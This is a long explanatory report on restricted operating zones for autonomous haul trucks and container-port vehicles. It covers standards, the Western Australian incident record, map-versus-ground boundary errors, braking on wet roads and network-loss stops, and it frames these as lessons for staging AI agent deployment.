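# Restricted Operating Domains as a Way to Stage the Deployment of Autonomous AI Agents

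## What a restricted operating domain is, and how mines and ports came to use one

A restricted operating domain is the set of places, conditions and actions within which an autonomous system may operate. Open-pit mines confine driverless haul trucks to designated roads and loading areas, and container ports run driverless vehicles between the quay and the storage yard. AI agents are AI models that pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser or business software. Developers restrict them in a similar way, by limiting their permissions and running them in sandboxes, which are computing environments that limit what an agent can reach. Mines and ports have been using restricted domains for longer, and one mining regulator has published short accounts of what went wrong.

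Each industry has its own term for a restricted operating domain. In mining it is the autonomous operating zone, which ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019) defines as a "designated area in which machines are authorised to operate in autonomous mode". The document is the international safety standard for such machines, and ISO reviewed and confirmed it in 2024. *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* (2020), a guideline from the New South Wales Resources Regulator, the Australian state's mine safety authority, uses the same wording. Farm machinery also has autonomous operating zones, and a standard from BSI, the British standards body, mentions both physical and virtual boundaries for them.

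For road vehicles, the term is operational design domain. BSI's glossary entry *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), following the vehicle engineering standard SAE J3016, defines it as the operating conditions that a given driving automation system is designed for. These include limits on weather, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. Only a level 5 system, the highest level of driving automation, has an unlimited domain, according to iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles*. A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving in June 2026 (UN News, 2026), and GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* covers operational design domains.

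In mining, a zone is a place where someone has authorised machines to run, whereas the road term, operational design domain, is a claim about the conditions a machine can handle. A haul truck can be inside its zone but outside those conditions, for instance when rain makes a ramp slippery. "Restricted domain" covers both ideas and adds the machine's actions, which matter more for software than for trucks. Mining engineers had a similar idea decades ago. A reference model for mine control systems that the US Bureau of Mines sponsored in 1989, quoted in *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023), called for a safety system to keep machines out of "forbidden volumes, both in physical space and in state space". State space is the range of conditions a machine can be in, such as its speed or the position of its arm.

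### Two uses, and the argument for staging

An operator can restrict a domain permanently, as part of the design for safety, or temporarily, as the first stage of a wider deployment. In the second case, the operator plans to relax the restriction once the machine has performed well.

The permanent use asks less of the evidence. Safety guidance from the University of York sets out what a developer has to show for a vehicle with defined operating conditions. The vehicle must operate safely while the conditions hold, it must detect when they no longer hold, and it must then reach a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by bringing itself to a condition of minimum risk. A developer who cannot show enough safety within the conditions may have to restrict them further. Nothing in this requires a prediction about how the vehicle would behave somewhere else. Staging does require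 one, and the argument for it runs in four steps:

1. A small domain limits the harm that a failure can do, because fewer people and less property are within reach.
2. The machine meets a narrower range of situations there, so the people around it can predict its behaviour better.
3. Running the machine in the small domain yields a record of its failures and near misses.
4. A good enough record justifies a larger domain, where the cycle starts again.

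Whether a restricted domain limits harm depends on who is inside it. The NSW Resources Regulator treats one death as the maximum reasonable consequence when a free-steered autonomous machine unexpectedly meets a person, and assumes that several people may die when it meets a group. A boundary therefore limits harm only if it keeps machines in and controls the people who enter. The sections on keeping machines inside the boundary and on letting people in cover how well boundaries do both. Predictability depends on the digital map matching the ground, which is covered in the section on drawing the boundary. The section on judging from the record describes what mines have learned from their incidents, and the one on widening examines whether a good record in one domain has been a reliable guide to the next. The three sections on AI agents apply the same four steps to software.

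Tighter restrictions make the first stage of a deployment safer, but they also make its record less useful for judging the next stage. A mine is safe for driverless trucks partly because the operator builds the roads, trains the other drivers and fits their vehicles with tracking equipment. A long clean record there is good evidence about those conditions, but much poorer evidence about a place where strangers drive and nobody controls the road surface, which is what an operator who wants to widen the domain needs to know about.

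Commercial pressure makes this worse. The NSW guideline warns mine operators of the "temptation to expand the scope" of autonomous machines without proper risk management, which it says is likely to weaken existing controls and hide the need for new ones.

### How the machines work, and who is still there

An autonomous haul truck, like a manned one, takes a load from an excavator, drives it to a crusher or dump, and comes back. It follows lanes on a digital map in the control system. The system reserves a stretch of lane, called a permission line, for each truck in turn. Near an excavator, the system can move the lanes from one side of the machine to the other. The truck finds its position by satellite and detects obstacles with sensors such as lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It brakes if something appears in its path and stops if it loses the network.

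The truck can detect objects but has little ability to identify them. Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote a study of BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine in Western Australia, which found that the trucks could not distinguish a tumbleweed from a lane divider or from a vehicle without tracking equipment. The trucks also could not detect that a road was wet, so staff had to notice the rain and set a speed zone on the affected stretch.

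Many people work in the zone even though nobody rides in the trucks. The NSW Resources Regulator lists inspections, maintenance, repairs, road upkeep and shift changes on manually controlled machines among the reasons to enter. People still operate the excavators and most of the dozers, graders and water carts that maintain the roads and loading areas. These machines carry a site awareness system, which shows the driver the autonomous trucks' paths on a screen and reports the machine's own position to the trucks. At Jimblebar, a vehicle without this system could enter only behind an escort that had it.

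Controllers supervise the fleet from a room that may be on site or far away. Rio Tinto runs its trucks in the Pilbara region of Western Australia from Perth, roughly 1,500 km away (Robotics and Automation News, 2018). One controller quoted by Haight and Burgess-Limerick said that each controller handled about 25 trucks, while one "builder" planned the work. Haight and Burgess-Limerick found that companies generally reported no redundancies from automation. The jobs moved, and the need for technicians who understand networks, sensors and software grew.

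An automated container yard uses several machines to move each container. At the APM Terminals Maasvlakte II terminal in Rotterdam, according to gCaptain, people use remote-controlled quay cranes to lift containers off the ship. A fleet of 62 battery-powered driverless vehicles carries the containers to the yard, where 54 automated rail-mounted cranes stack them. Other terminals use straddle carriers, tall wheeled frames that lift a container between their legs and can both carry and stack it. A yard has shorter routes than a mine and a paved surface, and most people can stay at its edges.

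### From Rotterdam to the Pilbara

The first automated terminal came out of a contract negotiation. ECT, a terminal operator in Rotterdam, had been exploring automation since 1983. It offered to build an automated terminal for its largest customer, the American shipping line Sea-Land, when Sea-Land could have left for another port. The two companies signed in April 1988, giving ECT five years to deliver the terminal, although suitable driverless vehicles did not yet exist.

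ECT began that summer on a test site, running one vehicle and one stacking crane separately. It then ran them together and kept enlarging the trials. Trials with ships in late 1992 exposed many software faults, which ECT fixed before Queen Beatrix opened the terminal on 25 June 1993. A crane team there had three people, compared with eight at a conventional terminal. This is a fairly pure example of staging, though ECT expanded the number of machines and tasks, and the finished system still worked inside a terminal designed around it.

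Brisbane followed in 2005 with the first driverless straddle carriers, which Patrick Terminals developed with the University of Sydney. The terminal's manager told Sexton (2025), in *Patricks celebrates Autostrad anniversary in Brisbane*, that it was only the third in the world to automate. Speakers at a later anniversary event recalled that people in 2005 had doubted whether automation would work soon enough, not whether it would work at all (Sexton, 2025, *Celebrations for 20 years of automation at Patrick Brisbane terminal*). Still, other ports have been slow to follow. Garrido, in *The past, the present and especially the future of automation*, put the automated share of container terminals at 3% in 2020.

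Mining started later and grew faster. By 2006 the De Beers Finch diamond mine in South Africa was running automated trucks underground, behind an access control system that kept unauthorised people out of the production area. Komatsu, a Japanese manufacturer, began a trial of automated trucks on the surface in 2005, at the Chilean state copper company Codelco's Radomiro Tomic mine, according to International Mining. Commercial operation began at another Codelco mine, Gabriela Mistral, in January 2008. Rio Tinto's West Angelas iron ore mine in the Pilbara came next. Mining Magazine's *Australia goes autonomous* recounts that Komatsu's president announced the system there on Christmas Day 2008.

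Ten years later Komatsu had more than 100 autonomous trucks at work. The world total across all makers reached 1,070 in 2022, including 706 in Australia, and forecasters expected it to pass 1,800 by the end of 2025. Mining Technology, using GlobalData figures, counted 2,080 trucks in July 2024 and 3,832 a year later. The earlier figures come from a different compiler, which may have counted differently, but the total clearly grew. China accounted for most of the increase between July 2024 and July 2025, going from 562 trucks to 2,090. In July 2025 Australia had 1,024, Canada 344 and Chile 208.

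Suppliers' figures for 2026 are higher still. The Chinese company CiDi reported shipping more than 1,900 trucks (Gonzalez, 2026, *CiDi reports 1,900 autonomous mining trucks shipped as deployment scales*), and another supplier, EACON, says it has delivered more than 3,000, according to Skillings. These figures are cumulative deliveries, so they are not directly comparable with counts of trucks in service.

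An operator can also add autonomous trucks without making any zone more open, by building another zone of the same kind. Until recently, most mines kept autonomous and manually driven trucks apart. Newer sites often run mixed fleets, with both on the same routes, which widens the domain.

### The Western Australian incident record

The main public record of what goes wrong with automated mining equipment comes from Western Australia. Mines there had to report certain incidents to the state regulator, and according to the Department of Mines, Industry Regulation and Safety's *Accident and incident data*, the regulator edited the reports it had received since January 2010 into short public summaries. For a study funded by the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), Haight and Burgess-Limerick searched these summaries up to May 2021 and found 61 incidents with automated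 equipment. Of these, 53 involved haul trucks and eight involved drill rigs, which bore holes for explosives.

| What happened | Incidents |
|---|---|
| **Haul trucks** | **53** |
| Manually operated vehicle encroached on an autonomous truck's permission line | 18 (7 ended in a collision) |
| Truck lost traction on a wet road | 10 |
| Mechanical or electrical component failed | 10 |
| Truck was under manual control at the time | 3 |
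| Collision or unexpected movement although all components worked as intended | 2 |
| Check driver switched the truck to manual mode by accident | 1 |
| Truck reversed into a parked truck after a communications loss | 1 |
| Smoke from a tyre | 1 |
| Lightning strike | 1 |
| No type given | at least 6 |
| **Drill rigs** | **8** |
| Collision or near collision with another rig | 3 |
| Smoke or fire | 2 |
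| Rig hit an earth bank or trough while moving | 2 |
| Rig hit a parked light vehicle | 1 |

In the largest group of incidents, a driverless truck encountered a vehicle with a person in it. In the published examples, these were mostly water carts and light vehicles with work to do in the zone, so a better outer fence would not have helped. The wet-road incidents are the clearest cases of a machine leaving its assigned space. Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024), in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, later sorted the truck incidents by type of failure, such as loss of situation awareness, over-trust, mode error and communications failure. Nearly all of these types concern how people and machines work together.

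The database helps explain how failures happen, but it is of little use for estimating their frequency because it gives neither the hours the trucks worked nor a matching count for manned trucks. Haight and Burgess-Limerick say they do not know whether autonomous trucks lose traction more often than manned ones. Company figures on accident rates fill part of that gap, but they have problems of their own.

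It also includes only the events that mines were legally required to report. Jimblebar's internal log covered a wider range of events, and the regulator may never have been told about minor lapses that mine operators would want to know about before widening a zone. The summaries are a few sentences long and often omit the cause. For example, when drill rigs struck other vehicles, the summaries typically don't explain why the obstacle avoidance system failed.

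Haight and Burgess-Limerick looked internationally and found detailed incident descriptions only in Australia. They also searched 91,957 American mine incident reports from 2010 to 2020 and found none that involved automated mining equipment. The analysis does not cover China, which now has more than half of the world's autonomous trucks. It also does not cover the years since May 2021, when the world fleet more than tripled and mixed fleets became common. New safety laws took effect in Western Australia in March 2022, and the state's WorkSafe Mines Safety now publishes monthly incident summaries, the latest for October 2026.

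## Drawing the boundary on the ground and in the control system

An operator setting up a restricted domain has to specify conditions as well as places, and decide in advance what will happen if a condition is not met. The table lists the main items in the Australian and international mining guidance, with typical responses.

| Item | What the operator fixes | Response when the condition fails |
|---|---|---|
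| Area | Outer limits, entry and exit points, position of crushers, fuel bays, workshops and parking areas | Controller stops the machines in the zone |
| Routes | Lanes, intersections, gradients, turning circles | Controller closes the affected lane or area |
| Speeds | A limit for each stretch of road | Controller lowers the limit |
| Weather and surface | Limits for rain, fog, lightning and wet roads | Controller slows or stops traffic; staff inspect the roads before reopening them |
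| Communications | Coverage, acceptable delay, backup links | Truck stops |
| Permitted machines | Autonomous models and system versions; manned vehicles and the equipment they carry | Vehicle stays out or enters with an escort |
| Permitted people | Training, authorisation, tasks allowed inside | Person stays out or enters with an escort |

Weather limits are hard to enforce. Haul trucks cannot detect that a road is wet, so a rain limit works only if a named person watches for rain and has the authority to slow the trucks. In the 2017 first edition of its mining standard, ISO required autonomous systems to adapt to their environment as long as conditions stayed within identified limits. People or automated systems could make the adjustments by changing speeds, disabling operations or closing areas.

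Speed limits have a similar weakness. The Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety's *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines* (2026), a general mine traffic code, recommends no more than three or four different limits, in multiples of 10 km/h. Under the code, a posted limit is the maximum for ideal conditions, and drivers should slow down when the road is poor. For an autonomous truck, someone has to enter the lower speed in the control system.

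A lost connection is simpler to handle, because a truck can detect it and stop. Two trucks did this when a trailer providing wireless coverage failed, according to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286*. The mine then had to send people into the zone to recover the trucks, which created another hazard.

### What the codes require before operation starts

Western Australia has asked operators for a detailed plan. Under the Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), a code of practice, a company proposing a new mine had to submit a project management plan to the regulator. The department also wanted an addendum from any existing mine that introduced autonomous machines, because it regarded this as a substantial change to operating conditions. The plan was to cover:

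- the autonomous and non-autonomous areas, and the tasks people would carry out inside the autonomous ones
- the system's limitations, its backups and how it fails to a safe state
- commissioning, training and the gradual increase in operations
- how the operator would investigate failures.

The department advised operators commissioning a system to survey a segregated test area, follow documented test procedures and record which version of the system each test applied to. Its general benchmark was that an autonomous operation should be at least as safe as a manned one, even after a loss of communications. Much of the code is advisory, and an operator may use another method that reaches the same standard, although a court can admit the code as evidence. The code predates the state's 2022 safety laws, and the chief inspector of mines told Australia's Mining Monthly that the regulator was reviewing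 it to fit the newer legislation and technology.

The NSW Resources Regulator's guideline centres on the operator's own risk assessment, which should cover how to establish the zone, control entry and exit, and handle stop systems, weather and cybersecurity. The operator should also identify critical controls, meaning those whose failure would significantly increase the risk even with all the others in place, and check them routinely. It also needs to review existing hazard plans, including how the machines perform in all anticipated conditions and how roads and intersections are designed. The regulator does not accept an increase in risk to workers, whatever the reason for automating.

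ISO's standard applies to the machines and their supporting systems as well as to the site. The current edition has almost the same scope as the 2017 edition, so the older text is a reasonable guide to the kind of requirements it sets, though not to the current wording. The 2017 edition required a documented risk assessment and a way to stop every machine from a safe distance. After such a stop, a machine could move again only when an operator intervened. Brakes and steering had to reach safe operating temperatures and pressures before a machine ran in autonomous mode.

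ISO also recommended that suppliers state the expected and maximum delay between a stop command and the start of braking. An operator needs these figures to decide how much room to leave between the machines' lanes and the edge of the zone. The two Australian documents are largely lists of topics for which the operator supplies the values, so two mines could follow the same guidance and still choose very different rain limits or safety margins.

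### Three layouts and what they cost

The Department of Mines and Petroleum advises operators to separate autonomous machines from manned operations where possible. How fully they can do this depends largely on how often people need to be inside the machines' operating area.

Patrick keeps people and automated carriers almost completely apart at its container terminal at Port Botany in Sydney. The company replaced its manual straddle carriers with automated ones in April 2015 and runs them in a fenced yard. According to its *2024 Annual Compliance Report* (2025), only carriers and containers occupy the yard while it is operating. The terminal has 58 automated carriers, about 45 of them available at any given time, and the yard usually holds 4,000 to 10,000 containers. Road trucks reverse into one of 28 lanes, where a carrier loads or unloads them. Automated cranes move containers between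 trains and the yard. Before anyone enters, staff have the carriers "noded out", in the terminal's phrase, so that people and moving carriers do not share the space.

This layout removes most of the chances for a carrier to hit a person, and the map of a paved yard seldom needs to change. But work has to pause when someone enters, and every exchange with the outside has to happen at fixed points along the edge. Most of the remaining contact between people and machines happens at those points, particularly in the truck lanes. An operator who later wants to run machines among people also can't rely much on a clean record from such a yard.

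An operator can isolate an underground section in much the same way, with rock walls replacing most of the fence and an access control system like the one at the Finch diamond mine. Haight and Burgess-Limerick cite estimates that automation raises the productivity of underground loaders by about 24% and cuts exposure to diesel particulates in copper mines by 16–20%. These figures cover automation as a whole, so they do not measure the time lost to isolation. That time is lost when people need to enter for inspections, repairs or refuelling, because either they or the machines have to wait.

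Open pits are harder to isolate because manned machines work alongside the autonomous trucks. Sharing the pit lets haulage continue during this work, but the operator has to equip the manned vehicles and train their drivers, and loses time whenever a truck brakes for one of them. Sharing is also less safe, as the Western Australian incident record showed. The Department of Mines and Petroleum suggests that mines consider separate roads for light vehicles. Separate roads reduce encounters but give the mine more road to build and maintain.

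Whatever the layout, the department advises companies to "start simple and small" and build up capacity gradually. A company opening a new mine can design the roads around the machines. At an existing mine, it may have to introduce the machines in phases, while manned traffic still uses roads designed for human drivers.

### One boundary, recorded twice

In each of these layouts, the boundary is both a map in the control system and a set of marks on the ground. The map combines a digital description of the terrain with the lanes and limits that staff draw on it. The marks include fences, signs, cones and windrows, which are banks of earth along the edge of a road or work area. Autonomous machines follow the map, while people mostly rely on what they can see, although some drivers also have a site awareness screen. If the map and the marks don't match, a person and a machine can end up in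 the same place even when both are following the rules.

A machine also has to know where it is on the map. The 2017 edition of the ISO standard listed inaccurate registration to the terrain model among the ways a positioning system can fail. A truck with this fault could cross a boundary that was drawn and marked correctly.

Keeping the map consistent with the ground takes constant work because digging changes the pit. The Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety distinguishes permanent haul roads from secondary ones, which last weeks or months, and temporary ones, which crews form and remove within a few weeks. It notes that many mining incidents have resulted from changes to the traffic system. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues report that routine requests for site access interrupt the control room staff who update the map, a task that needs sustained concentration.

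The boundary in the control system can differ from the one on the ground even when every line is drawn correctly. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues quote a 2022 study by Pascoe and others of a system meant to keep driverless trucks out of closed working areas. The system relied on people in light vehicles to lock each area electronically. When they forgot, or did not engage the button properly, trucks drove in. The people there believed the area was closed, but it was still open in the control system.

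A road's layout can also break the mine's own rules. In December 2014 a truck and a light vehicle stopped about four metres apart at a Y-shaped intersection in Western Australia. The screen had distracted the light vehicle's driver, but investigators found that the intersection also breached the site's traffic management plan and that the mine was already converting it to a T-shape.

### Jimblebar, 2014: a loop missing from the ground

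The clearest case of a mismatch happened at BHP's Jimblebar mine on 16 August 2014. According to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, autonomous trucks were hauling waste on a night shift when a control room operator directed one to turn right at an intersection and drive round a loop to bring it into position under an excavator's bucket.

Staff had released the loop for use in the control system, but nobody had put up signs, marked the intersection on the ground, or told the crews that the loop was in use. A manned water cart was coming the other way, and its driver did not know the truck's assigned path. When the driver realised where the truck was going, they tried to get clear, but the vehicles collided. The driver had minor injuries and the truck was badly damaged.

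Two other protections were in place. The truck detected the cart but, at about 40 km/h, could not respond in time. The cart had a site awareness system, but its driver was not fully aware of the truck's path. WorkSafe WA listed the driver's incomplete awareness as a contributory cause, along with inadequate change management for planning and assigning roads.

Haight and Burgess-Limerick count the collision as an encroachment by the water cart on the truck's permission line, which describes where the vehicles were but is misleading about what went wrong. The water cart driver had no sign on the ground that a truck might turn there, and the truck was on an authorised lane, following an instruction. An operator looking only for boundary breaches, in which a machine leaves its assigned space, would have found none. The Department of Mines and Petroleum listed this type of failure in its 2015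 code as a "failure to convert virtual intersection to actual on the ground".

### The 2018 drill: a wrong line on the map

On 27 May 2018, staff at another Western Australian open pit updated the boundary of an autonomous drill rig so the rig could move to a different part of the drilling pattern. On the way, it crossed a line of cones into an area where a manned drill was operating. Workers nearby saw the rig behind the manned drill and called the control room, where the operator stopped it about 15 metres from the manned drill. Nobody was hurt. The investigation found that the updated boundary was incorrect.

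Here the cones marked the manned area correctly and the map was wrong, the reverse of the Jimblebar error. The rig crossed the cones because it was held only to the limit in the control system, and perfect enforcement of that limit would not have stopped it. Haight and Burgess-Limerick classify the case as an input error. In its short summary, the regulator does not explain how the error got into the system or say whether anyone had checked the update.

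The rig stopped in time because it moved slowly and people happened to be watching. A truck travelling at 40 km/h covers 15 metres in less than a second and a half. A windrow would have given more protection than cones, because it physically obstructs a machine regardless of what the map contains. The Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety now recommends that mines close off restricted areas with hard barriers such as windrows rather than cones or bollards.

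### Checks before release

Change control has to come first, since nobody can check an edit they don't know about. The Department of Mines and Petroleum asks operators to approve changes before making them, log them, and carry out a review and acceptance test afterwards. At Jimblebar, a reviewer could have asked who else used the road and how they would learn about the new intersection. For the drill, change control would have required someone to check the new boundary, but an approver looking at the same wrong data could easily have approved it. Software updates need similar treatment. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues found that mines put considerable effort into testing them, partly because manufacturers provide little information about what has changed.

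An independent check of the map would probably have caught the drill error. Someone other than the person who drew the boundary could survey the cones and compare their coordinates with the line in the control system. The Department of Mines and Petroleum tells mine planners to verify data such as surveys, but it mentions independent auditing only as an option. At Jimblebar, checking that the loop was drawn correctly might not have helped, because the investigation found nothing wrong with its shape. The checker would also have had to go to the intersection and look for the signs.

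A hold on release would have dealt with Jimblebar more directly. The control system would keep a new lane closed until someone at the site confirmed that the markings were in place and the crews knew about the change. This rule would not have stopped the drill, because its cones were already there.

All three checks take time, especially where the layout changes often. A crew cannot put out new signs each time the lanes near an excavator move. There, an operator may do better to mark the outline of the whole loading area and have drivers treat any ground inside it as a possible truck path.

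## Keeping machines inside the boundary

An autonomous haul truck relies on its control system, rather than a physical guide such as a rail, to stay in its lane. The system measures the truck's position, reserves road for it and makes it brake when something goes wrong.

The control system uses the truck's satellite position to compare the truck's outline with the edges of its lane on the digital map. If the outline crosses an edge, the truck brakes. Even with an accurate position and map, this check detects a departure only after it has begun. It gives no warning that the tyres are about to lose their grip.

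The permission line keeps autonomous trucks away from each other because no two can hold the same stretch of lane at once. A reservation does not stop a manned vehicle whose driver misses it, or a truck that is sliding. People can also get around the system's restrictions. Haight and Burgess-Limerick heard of a software error that let a controller bypass an interlock and make a truck tip its load at a closed crusher.

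Obstacle detection covers objects the control system does not know about, such as a fallen rock or a vehicle without tracking equipment. The sensors have to detect the object early enough for the truck to stop, which did not happen in the 2014 collision at Jimblebar. In March 2016 the driver of a water cart on a ramp saw an autonomous truck on the screen and judged there was enough room to turn. The truck was approaching from the cart's off side, which impaired the view of the truck's sensors. It braked once the cart came into view, but its wheels locked and the two vehicles collided. People in the industry told Haight and Burgess-Limerick that the sensors are not effective in reverse, and that trucks have backed into obstacles they did not identify.

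Autonomous trucks do not have to rely on their own sensors to detect manned vehicles that have a site awareness system. Each vehicle reports its position, the control system projects a safety zone around it, and a truck makes an emergency stop if the zone overlaps its lane. If a vehicle stops reporting, its zone is no longer reliable. *Issues in obstacle detection for autonomous mining and construction vehicles*, an older robotics paper, makes this point about radio tags: "A dead tag is equivalent to no tag", because an autonomous vehicle cannot detect a faulty one. Something similar happened in October 2018, when a worker went to recover an autonomous truck that had stopped on a ramp. The worker drove it away before it had begun to broadcast its position, and it collided with a passing autonomous truck. Nothing in the cab showed the worker that the system was not yet working.

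The last protection is that a truck stops automatically when it loses its network connection. This is a sensible default because the truck can no longer receive new reservations or learn where other vehicles are. However, the stop may leave the truck in exception mode, in which it can move again once the cause clears. That endangers anyone sent to recover it, as the next section explains.

All of these protections end with the truck braking, so they all depend on the tyres gripping the road.

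### Wet roads

In the ten wet-road incidents in the Western Australian database, the water came sometimes from rain and sometimes from the mines, which water their roads to keep dust down. In February 2016 a truck approaching an excavator slid on a freshly watered road and crossed the edge of its lane. It steered back and stayed in the lane for about 45 metres, then crossed the edge again, which triggered a stop. It braked heavily, slid about 20 metres more and stopped about 4 metres outside the lane.

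In July 2017 an empty truck lost rear-wheel grip while descending a curved 7-degree ramp at 47 km/h. It applied medium braking and slowed to 9 km/h inside its lane. It then left the lane, which triggered emergency braking, and slid sideways until it stopped against a windrow. An initial investigation attributed the incident to overwatering of the ramp. Engineers who analysed the truck's data concluded that it had operated as designed, but the design relied on staff to deal with wet roads.

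The third case was worse. On 18 May 2018 a truck going down a waste ramp slid, turned through about 90 degrees and rolled onto its cab side. It had slid from a wet part of the ramp onto a dry part, where the tyres presumably regained grip while the truck was moving sideways.

No other vehicle was near any of these three trucks. Two other slides ended in collisions between autonomous trucks. The first happened at Jimblebar on 16 March 2019, at about 11pm according to Mining Magazine's *Autonomous trucks collide at Jimblebar*. During heavy rain, an empty truck lost traction and slid into the path of a loaded one. The state's director of mine safety, quoted in AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident*, put their speeds at about 14 km/h and 27 km/h. BHP told the regulator that it had not applied speed restrictions to the fleet because the weather changed so suddenly. The regulator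 issued an improvement notice requiring adequate controls while it investigated.

A speed limit that staff have to enter by hand may therefore come too late in a fast-moving storm. According to Mining Technology's *Two autonomous trucks collide in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar hub*, the state's code of practice had no guidance on heavy rain beyond a general statement about suspending operations "during adverse weather". In February 2020, eleven months after the Jimblebar collision, an autonomous truck ran into the back of another on a ramp after rain, at a mine not named in the database.

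Jimblebar already had a problem with slippery roads. *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) analysed truck incidents at a Western Australian mine from the financial years 2014 to 2018. Haight and Burgess-Limerick identify the mine as Jimblebar. Loss of traction on wet roads accounted for 27% of the driverless trucks' incidents, while slides accounted for 3.5% of the manned trucks' incidents (20 of 566). The two groups had fairly similar overall incident rates per hour driven, so the driverless trucks apparently slid roughly seven times as often. Some of that gap may come from recording, since a control system can log a lane departure that a driver would not have reported. Even so, the figures suggest that autonomous trucks lose traction more often than manned ones, which the state database cannot confirm or rule out.

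Pascoe and colleagues attribute the difference to drivers noticing things that the trucks cannot detect. A driver could see the rain getting heavier, slow down, and talk to other drivers about the state of the road.

### How far a truck travels after the stop command

A short calculation shows how much the surface matters. If a truck brakes in a straight line with constant friction, its braking distance is

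d = v² / (2g(μ cos θ − sin θ))

where v is its speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²), μ is the friction between tyres and road, and θ is the downhill slope. The truck in the July 2017 incident was travelling at 47 km/h, or 13.1 m/s, when it began to slide. For that speed, the formula gives:

| Assumed friction | Level road | Down a 7-degree ramp |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (good grip) | about 17 m | about 23 m |
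| 0.2 (slippery) | about 43 m | about 113 m |

The friction values are illustrative and were not measured at a mine. The distances also start when the brakes take hold, so each second between a hazard appearing and the brakes taking hold adds another 13 metres.

The slippery road makes the braking distance two and a half times as long on level ground and almost five times as long on the ramp. The increase is greater on the ramp because gravity pulls the truck downhill with a force of about 12% of its weight. With friction of 0.2, the brakes can resist with a force of about 20% of the truck's weight, which leaves only 8% to slow it. If friction fell below about 0.12, the truck would not stop on the ramp, however early it detected the hazard.

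The July 2017 incident allows a rough check of the friction value of 0.2. After emergency braking began, the truck took four seconds to stop from about 9 km/h, so it slowed by an average of about 0.6 m/s each second. The formula gives 0.75 m/s each second for friction of 0.2 on that slope. The comparison is loose because the truck was sliding sideways and the windrow may have helped to stop it, but 0.2 does not look too pessimistic for an overwatered ramp.

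Maptek's *Improving underground mobile mechanised mining productivity with safety in mind* (2026) describes a model in which manned underground trucks need a detection range of at least 80 metres at only 20 km/h. The 80 metres allows for the driver's recognition and reaction time, plus a safety margin. Many older systems detect only to 50 metres. In data from one mid-sized mine, more than 40% of empty trips were too fast for a 50-metre range when the other vehicle was out of sight. Maptek sells mining technology and the document recommends newer detection equipment, so the company has an interest in the result. But the document shows that a detection system can meet its specification and still give too little warning at the speeds trucks actually drive.

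A stop command therefore cannot contain a machine that cannot stop in time. On a slippery ramp, lower speed helps more than better sensors, because braking distance depends on the square of the speed. Halving the truck's speed from 47 km/h would cut the distance from 113 metres to about 28. But the truck has to slow down before it reaches the slippery part, so this works only if someone knows about the surface in advance. A windrow works without that knowledge. In July 2017 the truck came to rest against one after the control system had failed to keep it in its lane.

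### When the connection drops

The formula leaves out steering. Braking and turning share a tyre's limited grip, so a truck that brakes hard on a wet bend may leave its lane when gentler braking would have kept it there. An automatic stop can therefore cause a boundary breach.

Pascoe and colleagues wrote of Jimblebar, "Loss of network immediately stopped trucks and frequently caused lane breaches." Several trucks also slid out of their lanes when they stopped after suddenly detecting an object on the road. The trucks could not identify what they had detected, so some of these emergency stops may have created a risk to avoid a harmless object.

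A gentler stop would reduce the sliding, but the truck would travel further without a connection. That may be acceptable if the truck can slow down within a stretch of lane reserved for it. It is more dangerous if a manned vehicle has entered the stretch since the connection failed, because the truck would have only its own sensors to detect that vehicle. Better network coverage avoids the choice. When the regulator investigated the two trucks that had stopped after a communications trailer failed, it listed the network's limited redundancy as a contributing cause.

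Getting the connection back can also be dangerous. On 11 February 2019, an autonomous truck at Fortescue's Christmas Creek iron ore mine in the Pilbara reversed into a parked one. According to press reports quoted by Haight and Burgess-Limerick, the truck stopped when it lost its Wi-Fi connection. When coverage returned, its lidar detected the parked truck behind it, and it stayed where it was before reversing into the parked truck.

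Fortescue's chief executive, Elizabeth Gaines, said the collision "was not the result of any failure of the autonomous system" (Burton, 2019, *Australian miner Fortescue says two driverless trucks involved in low-speed incident*). The company also said nobody had been at risk of injury. It was converting 100 trucks to autonomous operation at the time and planned to more than double its driverless fleet. Gaines also said the company's autonomous trucks had safely travelled more than 24.7 million kilometres since 2012 (*Not so autonomous*, mining.com).

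Haight and Burgess-Limerick reject the denial. They consider it clear that there was some error involving communications between the truck and the control room, and point out that the outcome could have been quite different if an occupied light vehicle had been behind the truck. The two sides may be using "system" differently. If it means the software and equipment on the truck, the company could be right that every part worked as designed. But the truck cannot run autonomously without the network, and the rules for resuming after an interruption help keep it inside its boundary. If "system" includes the network and those rules, Haight and Burgess-Limerick have the better argument. The distance travelled also gives the company little support, because it doesn't show how often trucks had lost their connection and restarted with something close behind them.

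The published accounts do not explain why a truck drove into an obstacle it had detected. Without that explanation, operators of other mines cannot tell whether their own trucks could do the same.

### Why the breaches hurt nobody

The trucks in the five wet-road incidents described here had no drivers, and they hit no vehicles except other driverless trucks. The incidents damaged equipment and reduced the mines' production. Jimblebar, for example, suspended autonomous operations after the March 2019 collision.

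The same accidents could have killed a driver if the trucks had been manned. On 15 August 2018, three months after the driverless truck rolled over, a manned haul truck carrying ore went out of control on a ramp at a Western Australian mine and crashed into a windrow. The driver died, according to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 267*. The ramp had a gradient of 8–10%, less steep than the gradient of about 12% (7 degrees) in the 2017 incident. Manned trucks therefore lose control too, and taking the driver out of the cab removes the person most exposed to the danger, even if the truck slides more often.

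An incident in January 2018 illustrates the same point, although no boundary was breached. A lightning strike caused a tyre on an empty autonomous truck to explode, damaging the cab and engine. Staff stopped every autonomous truck on the site and cleared people from a 400-metre area around the damaged one. The mine had to report the event as a potentially serious occurrence, but Haight and Burgess-Limerick suggest it was closer to a serious incident that automation had avoided.

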